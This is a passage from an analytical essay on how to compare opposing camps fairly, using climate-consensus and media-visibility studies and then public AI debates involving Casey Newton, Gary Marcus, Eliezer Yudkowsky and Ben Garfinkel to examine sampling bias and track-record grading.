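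The team also compared the fifty most published researchers from each group, and readers of the blog RealClimate argued about whether this was fair. After the cutoff, there were roughly 800 convinced researchers and 90 unconvinced ones, so the top fifty were about 6% of the convinced group but more than half of the unconvinced group. Even if both groups had published at the same rate, the convinced fifty would have looked better. A defender replied that the purpose was to compare the best with the best, and that every other method also showed a huge gap. That is a fair answer if the question is which side has the stronger leading researchers, but the comparison exaggerates the difference between typical members.

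Other critics objected to the groups themselves. O'Neill and Boykoff (2010), in *Climate denier, skeptic, or contrarian?*, wanted to distinguish people whom the study had put together. Anderegg, Prall and Harold (2010), in *Reply to O'Neill and Boykoff*, agreed that finer distinctions would be ideal and that their method could not make them. But separating skeptics from contrarians would have required guessing at people's motives and funding, whereas anyone can check who signed a statement. Grouping people in AI by the statements they signed would put ethics scholars and accelerationists together if both had signed one dismissing extinction risk.

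Signatures can also be out of date or misleading. Roger Pielke Sr. thought Anderegg and colleagues had misclassified him because of a statement he had signed in 1992. They replied that moving him would only strengthen their results, since he was the only unconvinced researcher in the top fifty. That reply defends their findings but doesn't show that they classified him correctly. Gavin and Eric (2010), two of the climate scientists who write RealClimate, added that signers do not necessarily believe every point in a statement.

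Critics also questioned the use of IPCC authorship. Of the 619 contributors to the volume, 117 had signed a statement on the convinced side and one had signed an opposing statement. The study assumed that the other 500 or so accepted the report's main conclusions. Anderegg and colleagues argue that anyone who rejected those conclusions would probably have resigned. They also repeated the analysis using only signatures and got similar results, which is a better answer to the criticism.

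### Are the groups distinct and coherent?

Anderegg and colleagues defend their grouping with two tests that would be useful in other disputes. The groups are distinct if few people belong to both. Only three of the 1,372 researchers belonged to both, and two of those had mistakenly signed a statement they did not support. The groups are coherent if their members take the same side repeatedly. About 35% of the signers in each group had signed more than one statement from the same set.

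The first result is less impressive than it looks, because people seldom sign petitions that contradict each other, and those in the middle may sign neither. Suppose that in a field of 1,000 researchers, 100 are firmly convinced, 100 are firmly unconvinced and 800 are unsure. If only the 200 with firm views sign, the two groups of signers will not overlap, but they will leave out most of the field.

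Surveys can help find the people in the middle. Anderegg and colleagues cite a survey of 3,146 members of the American Geophysical Union, in which 97% of actively publishing climate researchers thought human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. The missing middle in climate science was therefore probably small. It may be much larger in the AI dispute, where many of Field's respondents were hard to place in either camp. Ines would probably find few of these people if she built her camps from open letters.

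The 35% is hard to interpret without a comparison figure. It could mean that signers have settled convictions, or that the same organizers approached the same people each time. Both tests are also about opinions rather than conduct.

### Contrarians and the most cited scientists

Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019), in *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*, compared 386 "contrarians" with 386 climate scientists. They took the contrarians from three public lists:

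- speakers at climate conferences held since 2008 by the Heartland Institute, a think tank that disputes mainstream climate science;
- lead authors of a 2015 report produced with the institute;
- people profiled by DeSmog, a website that documents what it regards as climate disinformation.

The scientists were the 386 people with the most citations in a database of about 200,000 research articles on climate change. The team then searched about 100,000 media articles, published between 2000 and 2016, for all 772 names. The articles came from newspapers, news sites and blogs, but not from social media.

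The team made the comparison with and without two restrictions. One limited the media to 30 mainstream outlets, such as the *Guardian*, Reuters and Fox News. The other limited the contrarians to the 224 who had at least one article in the research database and compared them with the 224 most cited scientists.

| Comparison | Articles naming contrarians | Articles naming scientists | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
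| All people, all outlets | 26,072 | 17,530 | Contrarians lead by 49% |
| All people, 30 mainstream outlets | 2,482 | 2,463 | Contrarians lead by 0.8% |
| 224 from each group, all outlets | 16,670 | 15,896 | Contrarians lead by 4.9% |
| 224 from each group, 30 mainstream outlets | 1,619 | 2,235 | Scientists lead by 38% |

These percentages follow from the counts, and three of them match the paper's. The paper mistakenly reports a difference of "just 1%" for the third row, but this has little effect on the argument, since the correct figure, 4.9%, is still far below 49%.

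The restriction to 224 people had such a large effect because it removed very different people from the two groups. Removing the 162 contrarians who had published no climate research cut the contrarians' total by 9,402 articles, or 36%, while removing the 162 least-cited scientists cut the scientists' total by only 1,634, or 9%. Much of the original gap therefore came from coverage of unpublished contrarians. The full list of contrarians included politicians and business people.

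AFP's *Climate deniers get more media play than scientists* (2019) quoted the 49% figure. A headline saying that leading scientists get more mainstream coverage than published contrarians would have been just as accurate.

Even the 49% depends on how one counts. The average contrarian appeared in 104 articles, 81% more than the average scientist, who appeared in 57.5. This gap is bigger because an article that names three contrarians counts three times in the average but only once in the total. The medians differ by an even larger ratio, with 22.5 articles for contrarians and 5 for scientists. At least half of the scientists, all of them among the most cited in their field, had appeared in five articles or fewer in almost 17 years.

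An article that names someone doesn't necessarily treat them as an authority. Petersen and colleagues examined 2,256 articles from six news organizations and found that the articles most often only mentioned the person. The full study's counts also include articles that dismiss the people they name, so a contrarian whom newspapers often criticize would have a high count.

### What the selection rules did

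The main problem with the study is that it selected the two groups by different rules. The contrarians included conference speakers, who make their views public, and people profiled on a website, who were probably already known. It selected the scientists by citations alone. The contrarians were therefore likely to have more media coverage and the scientists more citations, regardless of what journalists thought of either side.

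Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2020), in *Addendum*, largely accept this. They write that showing either gap alone would be "tautological given our group selection criteria". They say their results come instead from looking at both gaps together, and that contrarians get more coverage than scientists with similar publication or citation records.

Looking at both gaps together does not solve the problem. In an invented example, two identical camps each have 50 celebrities, with 100 media articles and two research papers apiece, and 50 scholars, with five media articles and 100 papers apiece. A researcher picks the celebrities from camp A and the scholars from camp B. Camp A then seems to get 20 times the coverage with a fiftieth of the research, or 1,000 times as many media articles per paper. If the researcher picked the scholars from camp A and the celebrities from camp B, camp B would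 seem to have the same advantage.

In the real data, the 224 contrarians averaged 15.4 media articles per publication, against 1.04 for the 224 scientists. Petersen and colleagues checked this against the 162 less cited scientists, who averaged 1.66. But those 162 were still among the 386 most cited of more than 50,000 climate researchers, so they too were chosen for their citations. Matching people by research record would not be enough either if the contrarians were still selected for speaking publicly and the scientists were not. A fairer study would select both sides by the same rule. For instance, a commenter on Judith Curry's blog suggested comparing the contrarians with people active in Greenpeace.

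Curry (2019), in *The latest travesty in ‘consensus enforcement’*, calls the study the worst paper she has seen in a reputable journal. She is a climate scientist on its list of contrarians. Her most telling example is Scott Denning, who strongly supports the IPCC's conclusions. According to Curry, the study counted him as a contrarian because he had spoken at a Heartland conference, where he argued for those conclusions. One error among 386 names hardly changes the totals, but it came directly from the study's rule, which classified people by where they had appeared rather than what they had said. In AI, the same rule would count a skeptic as a proponent for accepting an invitation to debate at a conference on extinction risk.

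Some of the names also came only from the contrarians' opponents. According to the *Addendum*, 226 of the 386 came from the Heartland conferences and the related report, and the other 160 came from DeSmog. Nine years earlier, Gavin and Eric had warned that classifying people by anything other than their own declared positions risked "guilt by association". Anderegg and colleagues mostly avoided this by using signatures.

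Eight people qualified for both of Petersen's groups, and the team kept them all as contrarians. Some had qualified for both by mistake because they shared a surname with a heavily cited scientist, while a few had made considerable contributions to climate research. Curry considers removing them from the list of top scientists cherry-picking. But their citations still counted on the contrarian side, so the decision probably narrowed the citation gap. The *Addendum* says that this overlap of about 1% would not alter the main findings.

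The equal group sizes were also a problem, because the study probably included a large share of the prominent contrarians but fewer than 1% of climate researchers. If reporters looking for balance quote one person from each side, the contrarian is likely to be on the study's list, but the scientist may well not be. Petersen and colleagues acknowledge that this could account for part of the gap. Equal samples can cover very different shares of two camps' media attention, though they may look fair to Ines too.

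A survey of both sides gives the media finding some support. In *Scientists’ Views about Attribution of Global Warming*, Verheggen, Strengers and colleagues (2014) found that respondents who considered human influence on the climate insignificant reported the most frequent media coverage of their views. However, according to PBL's *Climate science survey questions and responses* (2015), the team had added about 200 signers of statements against mainstream climate science to make sure the survey covered the main criticisms. This group made up almost 5% of respondents. People who sign public statements may well get more coverage than colleagues who don't, so the survey only partly avoids the problem.

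### Do citations measure conduct?

The gap in citations remained under every restriction. The 224 scientists had 3.8 times as many publications as the 224 published contrarians (12,665 against 3,367) and 7.6 times as many citations (992,206 against 130,833). Confusion between people with similar names probably inflated the contrarians' figures by a larger proportion than the scientists', so the true gap may be larger.

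But the gap was almost certain to survive, because the scientists were chosen for being highly cited, and changing the list of media outlets cannot affect how often researchers cite each other. Anderegg and colleagues provide better evidence. They did not select anyone by citations, and they still found a large difference when they selected people only by signatures, which is close to using the same rule for both groups.

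One objection is that journals may suppress research by the unconvinced. Anderegg and colleagues reply that they took their figures from Google Scholar, which includes journals open to such research. They also note that 30% of a sample of the unconvinced group had no documented doctorate or had one outside the natural sciences, compared with an estimated 5% in a survey of publishing climate scientists. This suggests a real difference in expertise, although it cannot rule out some unfairness by journals.

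Expertise is still different from epistemic conduct. A citation shows that another researcher found a paper worth mentioning, perhaps only to reject it. Citation totals also grow with career length and field size. They are closest to Goldman's appraisals by other experts, and they do not show whether someone answers the best objection or admits a mistake. Publication is slightly more relevant, since Anderson treats evading peer review as a sign of irresponsibility. But a politician who has published no climate research is not evading peer review as a scientist who withholds data is.

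People who deal responsibly with criticism have to engage with their opponents' work, but citations between the two groups are only a rough measure of that. The published contrarians cited the scientists twice as often as the scientists cited them, which could mean that contrarians engage more. But the scientists had also written nearly four times as many papers for others to cite, and Petersen and colleagues suggest that some of the contrarians' citations were attempts to discredit the scientists' findings. Someone would have to read the papers to find out whether those criticisms were fair and whether the scientists answered them.

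Citations would be an even worse guide to conduct in the AI dispute. Forum theorists publish much of their work on websites, so a count of journal citations would give many of them low scores no matter how carefully they answered their critics.

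## Marcus, Yudkowsky and company heads as stand-ins for their camps

The climate researchers compared hundreds of people on each side. In public arguments about AI, writers often use one person to represent each side. Gary Marcus represents the skeptics and Eliezer Yudkowsky the proponents, though some writers judge proponents by executives such as Sam Altman instead.

### Casey Newton's two camps

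In December 2024 the journalist Casey Newton divided AI's critics into two camps in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published in his technology newsletter, Platformer. He wrote that critics outside the industry, who post on social networks and in newsletters, think AI "is fake and sucks", while critics who build or study the systems think it is "real and dangerous". Newton agreed with the second group.

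He had just come from a conference in Berkeley for engineers, safety researchers, academics and people from government. He called it "long on existential dread" and said he heard nobody say that AI development should speed up, so the guests may have been more worried than most people who work on AI.

Each of Newton's labels combines a view about whether AI works with a view about whether it is dangerous. Neither label fits Marcus, who thinks language models are overrated and dangerous, or accelerationists, who think AI is powerful and mostly safe.

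Newton's evidence that AI is real included ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and a list of things AI had done that year, such as detecting tuberculosis from the sound of a patient's voice. In the opposing view, as he reconstructed it, language models predict text without understanding it, so they cannot become superintelligent. It also holds that more data and computing power bring diminishing gains, that researchers may never find a way around this, and that the companies will probably never earn back their investment. Newton added a conclusion that he said people rarely state, which is that superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon, if ever, and that language models will end up like NFTs, the digital collectibles whose market collapsed.

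He called this "a view that I have come to associate with Gary Marcus". Shortly afterwards he conceded that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly", but said that Marcus's arguments give academic credentials to people who believe it. If Marcus doesn't hold the view and is at most someone its holders like to cite, his conduct is not evidence of how they behave.

Marcus replied the next day in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. He agreed with Newton that AI needs real regulation and that society should prepare now for more dangerous systems. He wrote that even a 5% chance that he was wrong about diminishing returns would justify acting. But he rejected the view Newton had associated with him. He has always said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will come, just not soon, and that language models will survive as one tool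 among many. He had told Newton by email that AGI would come.

Newton did report some of this much further down in his essay, where he says that Marcus expects powerful AI but doubts that generative AI will deliver it. The comparison with NFTs also had some basis, since Marcus had predicted that generative AI would "soon flame out". Marcus replies that a company's value can collapse while people keep using its technology.

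Marcus also complained that Newton had used a "time-honored rhetorical trick" by equating a field with one individual. This complaint would stand even if Newton had described him perfectly. Marcus listed 15 more critics of language models, among them Emily Bender, Melanie Mitchell and Ed Zitron, and pointed out that Newton had mentioned none of them.

Writers sympathetic to Marcus also single him out. In an August article for *Fortune*, *‘It’s almost tragic’*, Lichtenberg (2025) wrote that the backlash against AI was validating what "one researcher and critic" had said for years. If Marcus's mistakes don't reflect on 15 other people, neither do his successes.

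### Riley's list

Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI and education, answered Newton in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (2024) with his own list, which has eight groups.

| Group | Two of the people Riley names | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive scientists | Melanie Mitchell, François Chollet | Language models reason and generalize poorly compared with people |
| Neuroscientists and linguists | Ev Fedorenko, Tom McCoy | Fluent language does not show understanding |
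| Critics of AI art and literature | Ted Chiang, Jane Rosenzweig | Machine imitation may damage human culture |
| Education skeptics | Audrey Watters, Dan Meyer | Schools are buying another overhyped product |
| The "DAIR wing" | Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender | AI continues a history of technology as a tool of oppression |
| The "neo-Luddite wing" | Ed Zitron, Brian Merchant | The business model is bad and workers will suffer |
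| Skeptics of AI doom | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor | AI does real harm but will not kill everyone |
| Technical skeptics | Simon Willison, Colin Fraser | People should understand how the systems work and fail |

Riley asked whether each group's members believe that AI is fake or that it sucks. He answered no for seven groups and "kind of" for the neo-Luddites. He put Marcus in a separate category because Marcus fits several groups, though not the neo-Luddites.

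Riley also pressed Newton on Bluesky to name skeptics other than Marcus. By Riley's account, Newton offered only Zitron and Pivot to AI, a site by Amy Castor and David Gerard. Riley had placed all three people in the neo-Luddite wing, and he concluded that Newton had mistaken one branch of the movement for the whole. A quick answer on social media is weak evidence of what Newton had in mind, since he may have typed the first names he remembered. But the answer is consistent with Newton's essay, whose description of skeptics fits the neo-Luddites better than Marcus.

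Riley has a stake in the dispute, since he belongs to the movement he describes and counts Marcus as a friend. He warns that his list is incomplete and that some people on it might refuse the label. He also doesn't say how large any group is or how many readers it has. If Zitron has more readers than all the linguists together, Newton may have given a fairly accurate picture of what the public hears from skeptics, even though it doesn't fit most of them.

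Riley's list is also limited as a basis for comparing AI risk camps, because it sorts people who doubt AI's abilities, its benefits or its makers. Only the skeptics of doom are included because they reject catastrophe. In a footnote, Riley places both LeCun, a skeptic of AI risk, and Bengio, a proponent, close to the cognitive scientists, since both have said that today's language models are limited. Ines would need to ask each person about catastrophe before using the list as a sampling frame.

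Newton returned to the subject in Platformer's *What I learned from the “AI is fake and sucks” debate*. The fullest accounts of that piece come from his critics. In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, Karpf reports that Newton still thought his framing was fair and believed the skeptics were kidding themselves. According to Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences*, Newton also cited his reporting on deepfakes as evidence that he took present harms seriously. In *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, Marcus objected that Newton had accused skeptics of intellectual dishonesty and had not apologized for misrepresenting them.

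Some of Newton's critics then treated him much as he had treated Marcus. The article in Disconnect presents his essay as an illustration of what is wrong with technology journalism. It cites research on how reporters covered the gig economy, but Newton is its main example, though it also praises his investigation of working conditions for Facebook's content moderators.

### What Newton's argument still shows

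Newton's argument is strong against people who deny that AI has improved or who call it useless. He accuses them of focusing on what AI does badly while its builders extend what it can do. Marcus had published prompts that made earlier models look foolish, and GPT-4 got them all right. Newton also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who describes a repeating cycle in which a critic finds an easy task that the newest model fails, says the task requires true intelligence, and picks a slightly harder one when the next model succeeds.

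Marcus answered that companies may have trained newer models on the examples he published, and that the models still miss slight variations. This is a proper reply because anyone can test it by writing new variations. Newton is right to complain about people who respond to every improvement by repeating that AI is fake, because that doesn't address the improvement.

Karpf, a professor at George Washington University and a skeptic himself, grants the point. He can see why skeptics look evasive when they say AI can manage text but not images, then images but not video, without admitting how fast it is improving. He adds that enthusiasts have made plenty of mistakes too, such as predicting that AI would soon stop making things up and that GPT-5 would arrive in the summer of 2024.

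Later events supported Newton's side of this argument. In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In March 2026, a Hacker News user pointed to the computer scientist Donald Knuth's recent writing about what Anthropic's model Claude could do. Knuth had just published a paper called *Claude's Cycles*. Anyone who expected language models to stay near their 2024 level was badly wrong. But Newton can be right about progress and still have picked the wrong person to represent those who denied it.

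It is also unclear how many people denied it. In 2025 the journalist Max Read compared Newton's essay with similar pieces by Nate Silver and Ezra Klein and asked whom they were answering. Newton named Marcus and then partly withdrew the charge, Silver seemed to be answering two tweets, and Klein named nobody. Read thinks their real target was a dismissive mood on social media, which sometimes annoys him too. A mood can be common and influential, and writers may fairly answer it, but there is no record of replies to objections by which to judge its conduct. Judging the critics on Riley's list instead doesn't solve that problem.

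A skeptic may also be wrong about the technology and right about the money, or the reverse. On a Carnegie Endowment podcast, the host Jon Bateman separated technological critics such as Marcus and LeCun from those who say the industry's finances don't add up. AI's success in mathematics refutes some of the skeptics' technological claims, but it doesn't show that AI companies will make a profit.

### Yudkowsky and the 2025 book

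In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Mowshowitz, in *AI #134*, called its release "book week", gathered reviews, and mentioned seeing a subway advertisement for it. Someone like Ines, who picks familiar names, could easily have come across the case for AI risk through the book's publicity.

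People introducing the book often start with Yudkowsky's place in history. *Longreads + Open Thread*, from the newsletter The Diff, says that he "in a real sense, invented the field" of worrying about superhuman AI. That is a good reason to read him, but a newcomer might assume that the founder's view is the standard one and that other proponents hold weaker versions because they lack his nerve.

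*On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) distinguishes Yudkowsky from the wider camp worried about AI risk. Ben Garfinkel credits Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom with doing the most to develop and popularize the concern, but stresses that many other experts are also very worried. Garfinkel's own estimate of existential risk from misaligned AI this century was a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, which he still called extremely high. Yudkowsky was by then writing as if the chance were virtually 100%.

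Even Yudkowsky's colleagues may not have shared his estimate. In the discussion below Garfinkel's post, one commenter cited an anonymous survey in which two answers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were between 96% and 98%. But only five of the institute's researchers had answered and said where they worked. The person replying was very uncertain how many of the others would give an estimate above 90%.

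This matters when a reviewer finds a fault in the book. If the fault is that the authors are too certain, a proponent who puts the risk at 5% can agree and stay worried. A reviewer who wrote that "the doomers" had failed to prove their case would be wrong about that proponent. But if the fault is in a premise that most proponents share, such as the idea that AI systems will tend to seek power, the criticism applies to them too. The reviewer would have to check what other proponents rely on to know which kind of fault it is.

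Proponents of the case for AI risk can also go too far in separating themselves from Yudkowsky, for example by praising him as a founder when he persuades people but calling him an outlier when he embarrasses them. Garfinkel argues that the early case for AI risk, in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as well as in Yudkowsky's essays, depended on AI improving extremely suddenly. He says many researchers later found that assumption less convincing, but others dispute how far opinion has moved. If Garfinkel is right, the weakness was in the standard argument of the time, and proponents who relied on it could not blame Yudkowsky alone.

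Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who replied to Garfinkel, observed that the effective altruism community had moved strongly in Yudkowsky's direction over the previous decade. (Effective altruists try to find the most useful ways of doing good, and many are proponents.) Yudkowsky is therefore a reasonable choice if Ines wants the most influential proponent, but he is not a typical one, at least in his probability of catastrophe.

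### Company heads and the charge of marketing

Other critics judge proponents by the executives who warn about AI while selling it. Disconnect says that Altman promoted the idea of superintelligence when governments began discussing regulation after ChatGPT's release, because accepting the idea leads to rules that suit the industry. Karpf sees a similar self-interest in Altman's optimistic forecasts, and thinks Altman says AI will "solve all of physics" to attract investors, who will not get their money back if it doesn't.

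If these critics are right about the motive, the executives' warnings are weak evidence of danger, but they aren't evidence of safety. An executive who would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real provides no evidence either way, like Goldman's uncritical followers. The listener still has to consider what everyone else says.

Newton came to a similar view. The summary of one of his 2026 Platformer articles calls the leading companies "lousy messengers on AI safety" but says it would be foolish to ignore them. The summary of another describes the industry as "begging for a slowdown". Asking for a slowdown would be an unusual way to market a product, although a company that is ahead might benefit if its rivals had to stop too.

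The charge that warnings about AI risk are marketing doesn't apply to proponents who have no AI product to sell. Bengio's letter to employees of the leading companies would hurt those companies if it worked. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants to halt the development that the companies depend on. Ethics scholars who give extinction a small but serious probability are often among the industry's harshest critics.

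Some warnings also predate the companies they might seem to promote. Yudkowsky was writing about dangerous technology in 1999, long before OpenAI existed, so he can't have been promoting its products. But in those years he feared nanotechnology above all, and his institute planned to build a superintelligence to protect against it. In 2001 the institute described Flare, its unfinished programming language, as "really good" and unlike anything seen before. A critic at the time could fairly have said that he was warning of a danger and promoting his own solution.

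People who leave a company over safety give something up to speak out. Fortune (2026) discusses Jacob Coxon's resignation together with earlier departures, including those of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike from OpenAI in May 2024. Leaving did not end all their interests in the industry, since Sutskever went on to found another AI company and Leike joined Anthropic. Still, it is hard to explain a resignation as an attempt to promote the employer.

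A resignation is better evidence that the employee is sincere than that the danger is real. Suppose each employee has a 10% chance of resigning in protest if the danger is real and a 2% chance if it isn't. If Ines picks one employee at random and learns that he resigned in protest, the odds that the danger is real should go up fivefold. But if she learns about resignations from the news, she will hear about the most dramatic ones, and a company with 1,000 employees would produce about 20 protest resignations even if there were no danger. Ines would need to know how many people left and how many stayed.

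Proponents without a product may have other incentives, such as book sales, donations and attention, and so may skeptics. Marcus has written six books, and lab insiders who call AI safe often own shares in the companies that make it. If Ines discounts statements that serve the speaker's interests, she has to do it for both camps. An accelerationist investor's claim that regulation is unnecessary deserves at least as large a discount as an executive's claim that AI is dangerous.

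### Which statements stand for a person

After choosing a person, Ines still has to choose what to read. Karpf admits that anyone who searched his posts on Bluesky could find him saying some version of "AI is fake and it sucks", probably while laughing at a headline. He also published an essay in April 2023 on two ways technologies fail. Some work as intended but cause unexpected trouble when many people use them. Others spread into important institutions even though they never worked properly, like a gunshot detection system that wasted police officers' time. He thinks it is unfair to label a whole camp by its most glib remarks when the same people have written serious criticism.

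How fair a commentator appears depends on how her work is counted. In an invented example, she has published 300 short posts, 20% of which treat the other side fairly, and 20 essays, 80% of which do. If every item counts equally, her score is 24%. If posts and essays each count for half, it is 50%. If each post has 40 words and each essay 2,000, counting by words gives 66%. None of these figures is the true one. Counting items comes closest to what someone scrolling through a feed would see, if the feed shows every item equally often. The essays are better evidence of how well she can argue when she takes time.

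Reviewers and coauthors can remove a careless sentence from a paper before publication, but an interviewee has to answer at once, and an editor may then cut qualifications from the answer. Newton based his picture of Marcus on blog posts, a newspaper interview and an exchange of emails. Marcus complains that Newton published the essay two hours after receiving his notes.

Whether Ines notices that someone admitted a mistake can even depend on the format she reads. In *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, Marcus says he was wrong about Winograd schemas, sentence puzzles in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. AI solved them sooner than he had expected. He puts this in parentheses after a long list of his successful predictions, and refers readers to a technical article from 2023 for the details. Someone who sampled only his social media posts could easily miss it.

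### Garfinkel's "cherry-picked" examples

The choice of statements was the main point of dispute over Garfinkel's post. He wanted to show that readers should not give Yudkowsky's risk estimates more weight than those of other smart people who had thought about AI for a long time. To do so, he listed five predictions or arguments that he considered overconfident:

1. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to cause extinction by default.
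2. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
3. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers with little computing power creating an AI that rewrote itself and rapidly became enormously powerful.
4. In the early 2010s he treated arguments for AI risk as close to decisive although they had important gaps.
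5. In the mid-2010s he relied on a mathematical argument about rational agents that later critics found had few implications for real AI systems.

Garfinkel called the examples "cherry-picked" in the heading and said a full review would surely look better for Yudkowsky. In a footnote he wrote that cherry-picking is normally bad even when the writer admits it, but he hoped it was fair here because Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often drew attention to his own successes. That defense works for readers who know the successes, but other readers see a list of failures with a warning, and the experiment on welfare recipients suggests such warnings often do little.

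Garfinkel later explained that he had read old papers, posts and mailing lists to learn the history of the field, and had picked the examples that first came to mind. He had planned to present them as the beliefs that guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, but he realized that he couldn't defend this claim and that the sample was quite possibly biased, so he called the examples cherry-picked instead. In his reflections, he describes leaving this out of the original post as "a significant oversight".

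One objection was that the nanotechnology prediction was no worse than a silly high school essay. Garfinkel replied that few people of that age found an organization and spend years trying to prevent an extinction they expect within about a decade. He also thought the old prediction strikingly similar to Yudkowsky's current one. This is a good argument for including it. But the first two examples are the only ones Garfinkel calls fairly clear-cut, and both began before 2003, while Yudkowsky has disavowed his work up to that year. Most of the other examples are disputable, apart from a 2005 post in which Yudkowsky still expected very few people to build AGI.

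If Ines ignores what Yudkowsky wrote before he was 25, she should apply the same cutoff to everyone else. This rule would favor people who began publishing early, because it would exclude their worst work.

Ngo objected more broadly that people with clean records had mostly avoided making big claims, and that for someone breaking new ground "a mixed track record is the price of entry". On this view, lists like Garfinkel's would reward people who say little. Garfinkel answered that originality and reliability are different. The first person to take an idea seriously may have been early partly because of overconfidence, and may be too attached to the idea to judge it well.

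Both of them have a point, and the right sample depends on what a reader wants from Yudkowsky. A reader looking for neglected ideas should ask how often his unusual ideas proved important, and can forgive many failures. But a reader who wants to adopt his estimate of the probability of extinction should ask how often his confident forecasts came true. A list of failures alone can't show that rate, because it leaves out how many forecasts he made.

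Garfinkel raised the possibility that someone could make an equally damaging list about any public intellectual. Another researcher could easily test this by spending the same number of hours on the early writings of Marcus or LeCun. The 2008 debate offers a small comparison, since Garfinkel notes that Hanson praised Cyc, a project that now looks like a dead end.

### An attempt to grade everything

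Marcus has published a selected list of his own predictions that makes him look good, much as Garfinkel's list makes Yudkowsky look bad. In *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, he says he warned in 2016 that driverless cars would keep meeting unusual situations they couldn't handle, and in 2022 that chatbots would be linked to deaths. He also lists seven economic predictions from March 2024 and says they all held up. Someone who had made hundreds of predictions could produce a list like this even if their success rate were ordinary.

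The obvious remedy is to grade everything a person has written. The closest attempt is davegoldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (2026). He used Claude and ChatGPT to extract 2,218 testable claims from the 474 posts Marcus had published in his newsletter since May 2022, and to score them against the evidence available on March 2, 2026. Marcus was right more often than wrong on the claims that could be checked, and did best when he was specific and technical.

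This removes the suspicion that someone picked the claims to make Marcus look good or bad, but it creates other problems, several of which users raised in a Hacker News thread about the grading. No human had verified the verdicts. The main results came from Claude's judgment, without a published table of the evidence for each verdict, and davegoldblatt agreed that it was circular to have a language model score claims about language models. ChatGPT did a cross-check using AI companies' own documents, but one user doubted that a company's blog would ever confirm a claim that the company was bad.

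Another complaint was that Marcus mixes safe claims with bold ones. A commentator might say 90 times that language models make mistakes and ten times that the industry is about to collapse. If only the first claim is true, he scores 90%, even though readers may remember him for predicting the collapse. Ines could group repeated claims and count each group once, which would give this commentator 50%. She could also give more weight to claims that other informed people denied at the time.

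The grading covers only Marcus's newsletter, not his papers, books, interviews or social media posts. It also covers no one else, so to learn whether skeptics predict better than proponents, Ines would need a proponent's writing graded with the same models, cutoff date and rules for what counts as testable.

The cutoff date can change the verdict. In December 2024, when reports said that GPT-5 was late and that scaling was bringing smaller gains, Karpf sided with Marcus. In *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason*, Marcus (2025) quoted a study that found language models fell well short on olympiad-level mathematics problems. The study may have described the models of the time accurately, but AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the olympiad in July 2025, and by the end of 2026 the study was no guide to what AI could do in mathematics.

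His forecasts about money may be starting to look more accurate. One Hacker News user read the March results as an admission that Marcus had been wrong about a crash. On November 5, 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote that the generative AI bubble "may finally have popped", and the next day he put the market's losses at $2.5 trillion. A grader who rescored him in December might lower his marks for mathematics and raise them for finance. But a forecast of a crash that gives no date can't be proved wrong, so Ines should give it little credit when a crash comes.

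Some claims are hard to score even now. Marcus told Newton that if generative AI improved, it would probably be because developers had added something other than data and computing power. The systems of 2026 do use additions, such as programs that check their work. Marcus could say that these systems are the hybrids he has recommended for decades. One Hacker News user made almost that argument against him, saying that he had failed to notice that AI agents were what he wanted. A critic could reply that most of the reasoning still comes from a language model. Marcus and his critics would have needed to agree beforehand on what would count as an addition.

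Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario is also partly wrong and partly unresolved. It had an AI taking over the world from a basement, without enormous computing power and before AI was in wide use. By late 2026 the strongest AI systems ran on enormous amounts of computing power, and hundreds of millions of people had used AI without such a takeover, so those parts were wrong. Whether AI will at some point improve itself abruptly is still an open question.

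### Being wrong and handling it badly

None of these scores measures epistemic conduct directly, since a careful person can make a reasonable forecast that fails. As Karpf recalls, Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would replace them within five years. He was wrong about the date, but to grade his conduct, Ines would have to find out what evidence he had in 2016 and what he said after the five years passed.

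Karpf suggests giving people less leeway the more power they have, since a minister might cancel a railway because he believes a billionaire's forecast. This is sensible advice for a journalist deciding whom to investigate, but as a grading rule it would penalize the camp with more billionaires even if both camps made the same mistakes and handled them equally well.

Only one item in Garfinkel's post is about handling mistakes. He says that Yudkowsky never seemed, at least in public, to take his mixed record into account, and wrote as if he thought highly of his own forecasting. Garfinkel hedges this claim because he hadn't read everything. He acknowledges that Yudkowsky has written about early errors, but says those essays are mainly about why Yudkowsky took so long to see the danger of misaligned AI, not about why his predictions failed. If that is right, Ines can learn more about Yudkowsky's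 conduct from it than from the nanotechnology prediction, and she could check it by reading the essays.

Marcus gets some credit for admitting he was wrong about Winograd schemas, though one admission beside a long list of successes isn't much. Newton's admission about cryptocurrency is a better example. According to Disconnect, he conceded in 2022 that the skeptics had been right, and later said he deeply regretted having tried to keep an open mind.

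Garfinkel did more than any of them. In his reflections he wrote that his central claim lacked enough support, that he should have explained how he chose the examples, and that he might remove the one about rational agents. He also listed six positions he still held and gave his reasons. If Ines counts a risk of a few percent as serious, he fits her definition of a proponent. But her rule of taking the most familiar names would have left him out, because he is much less famous than Yudkowsky.

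## When a leader's conduct counts against the camp

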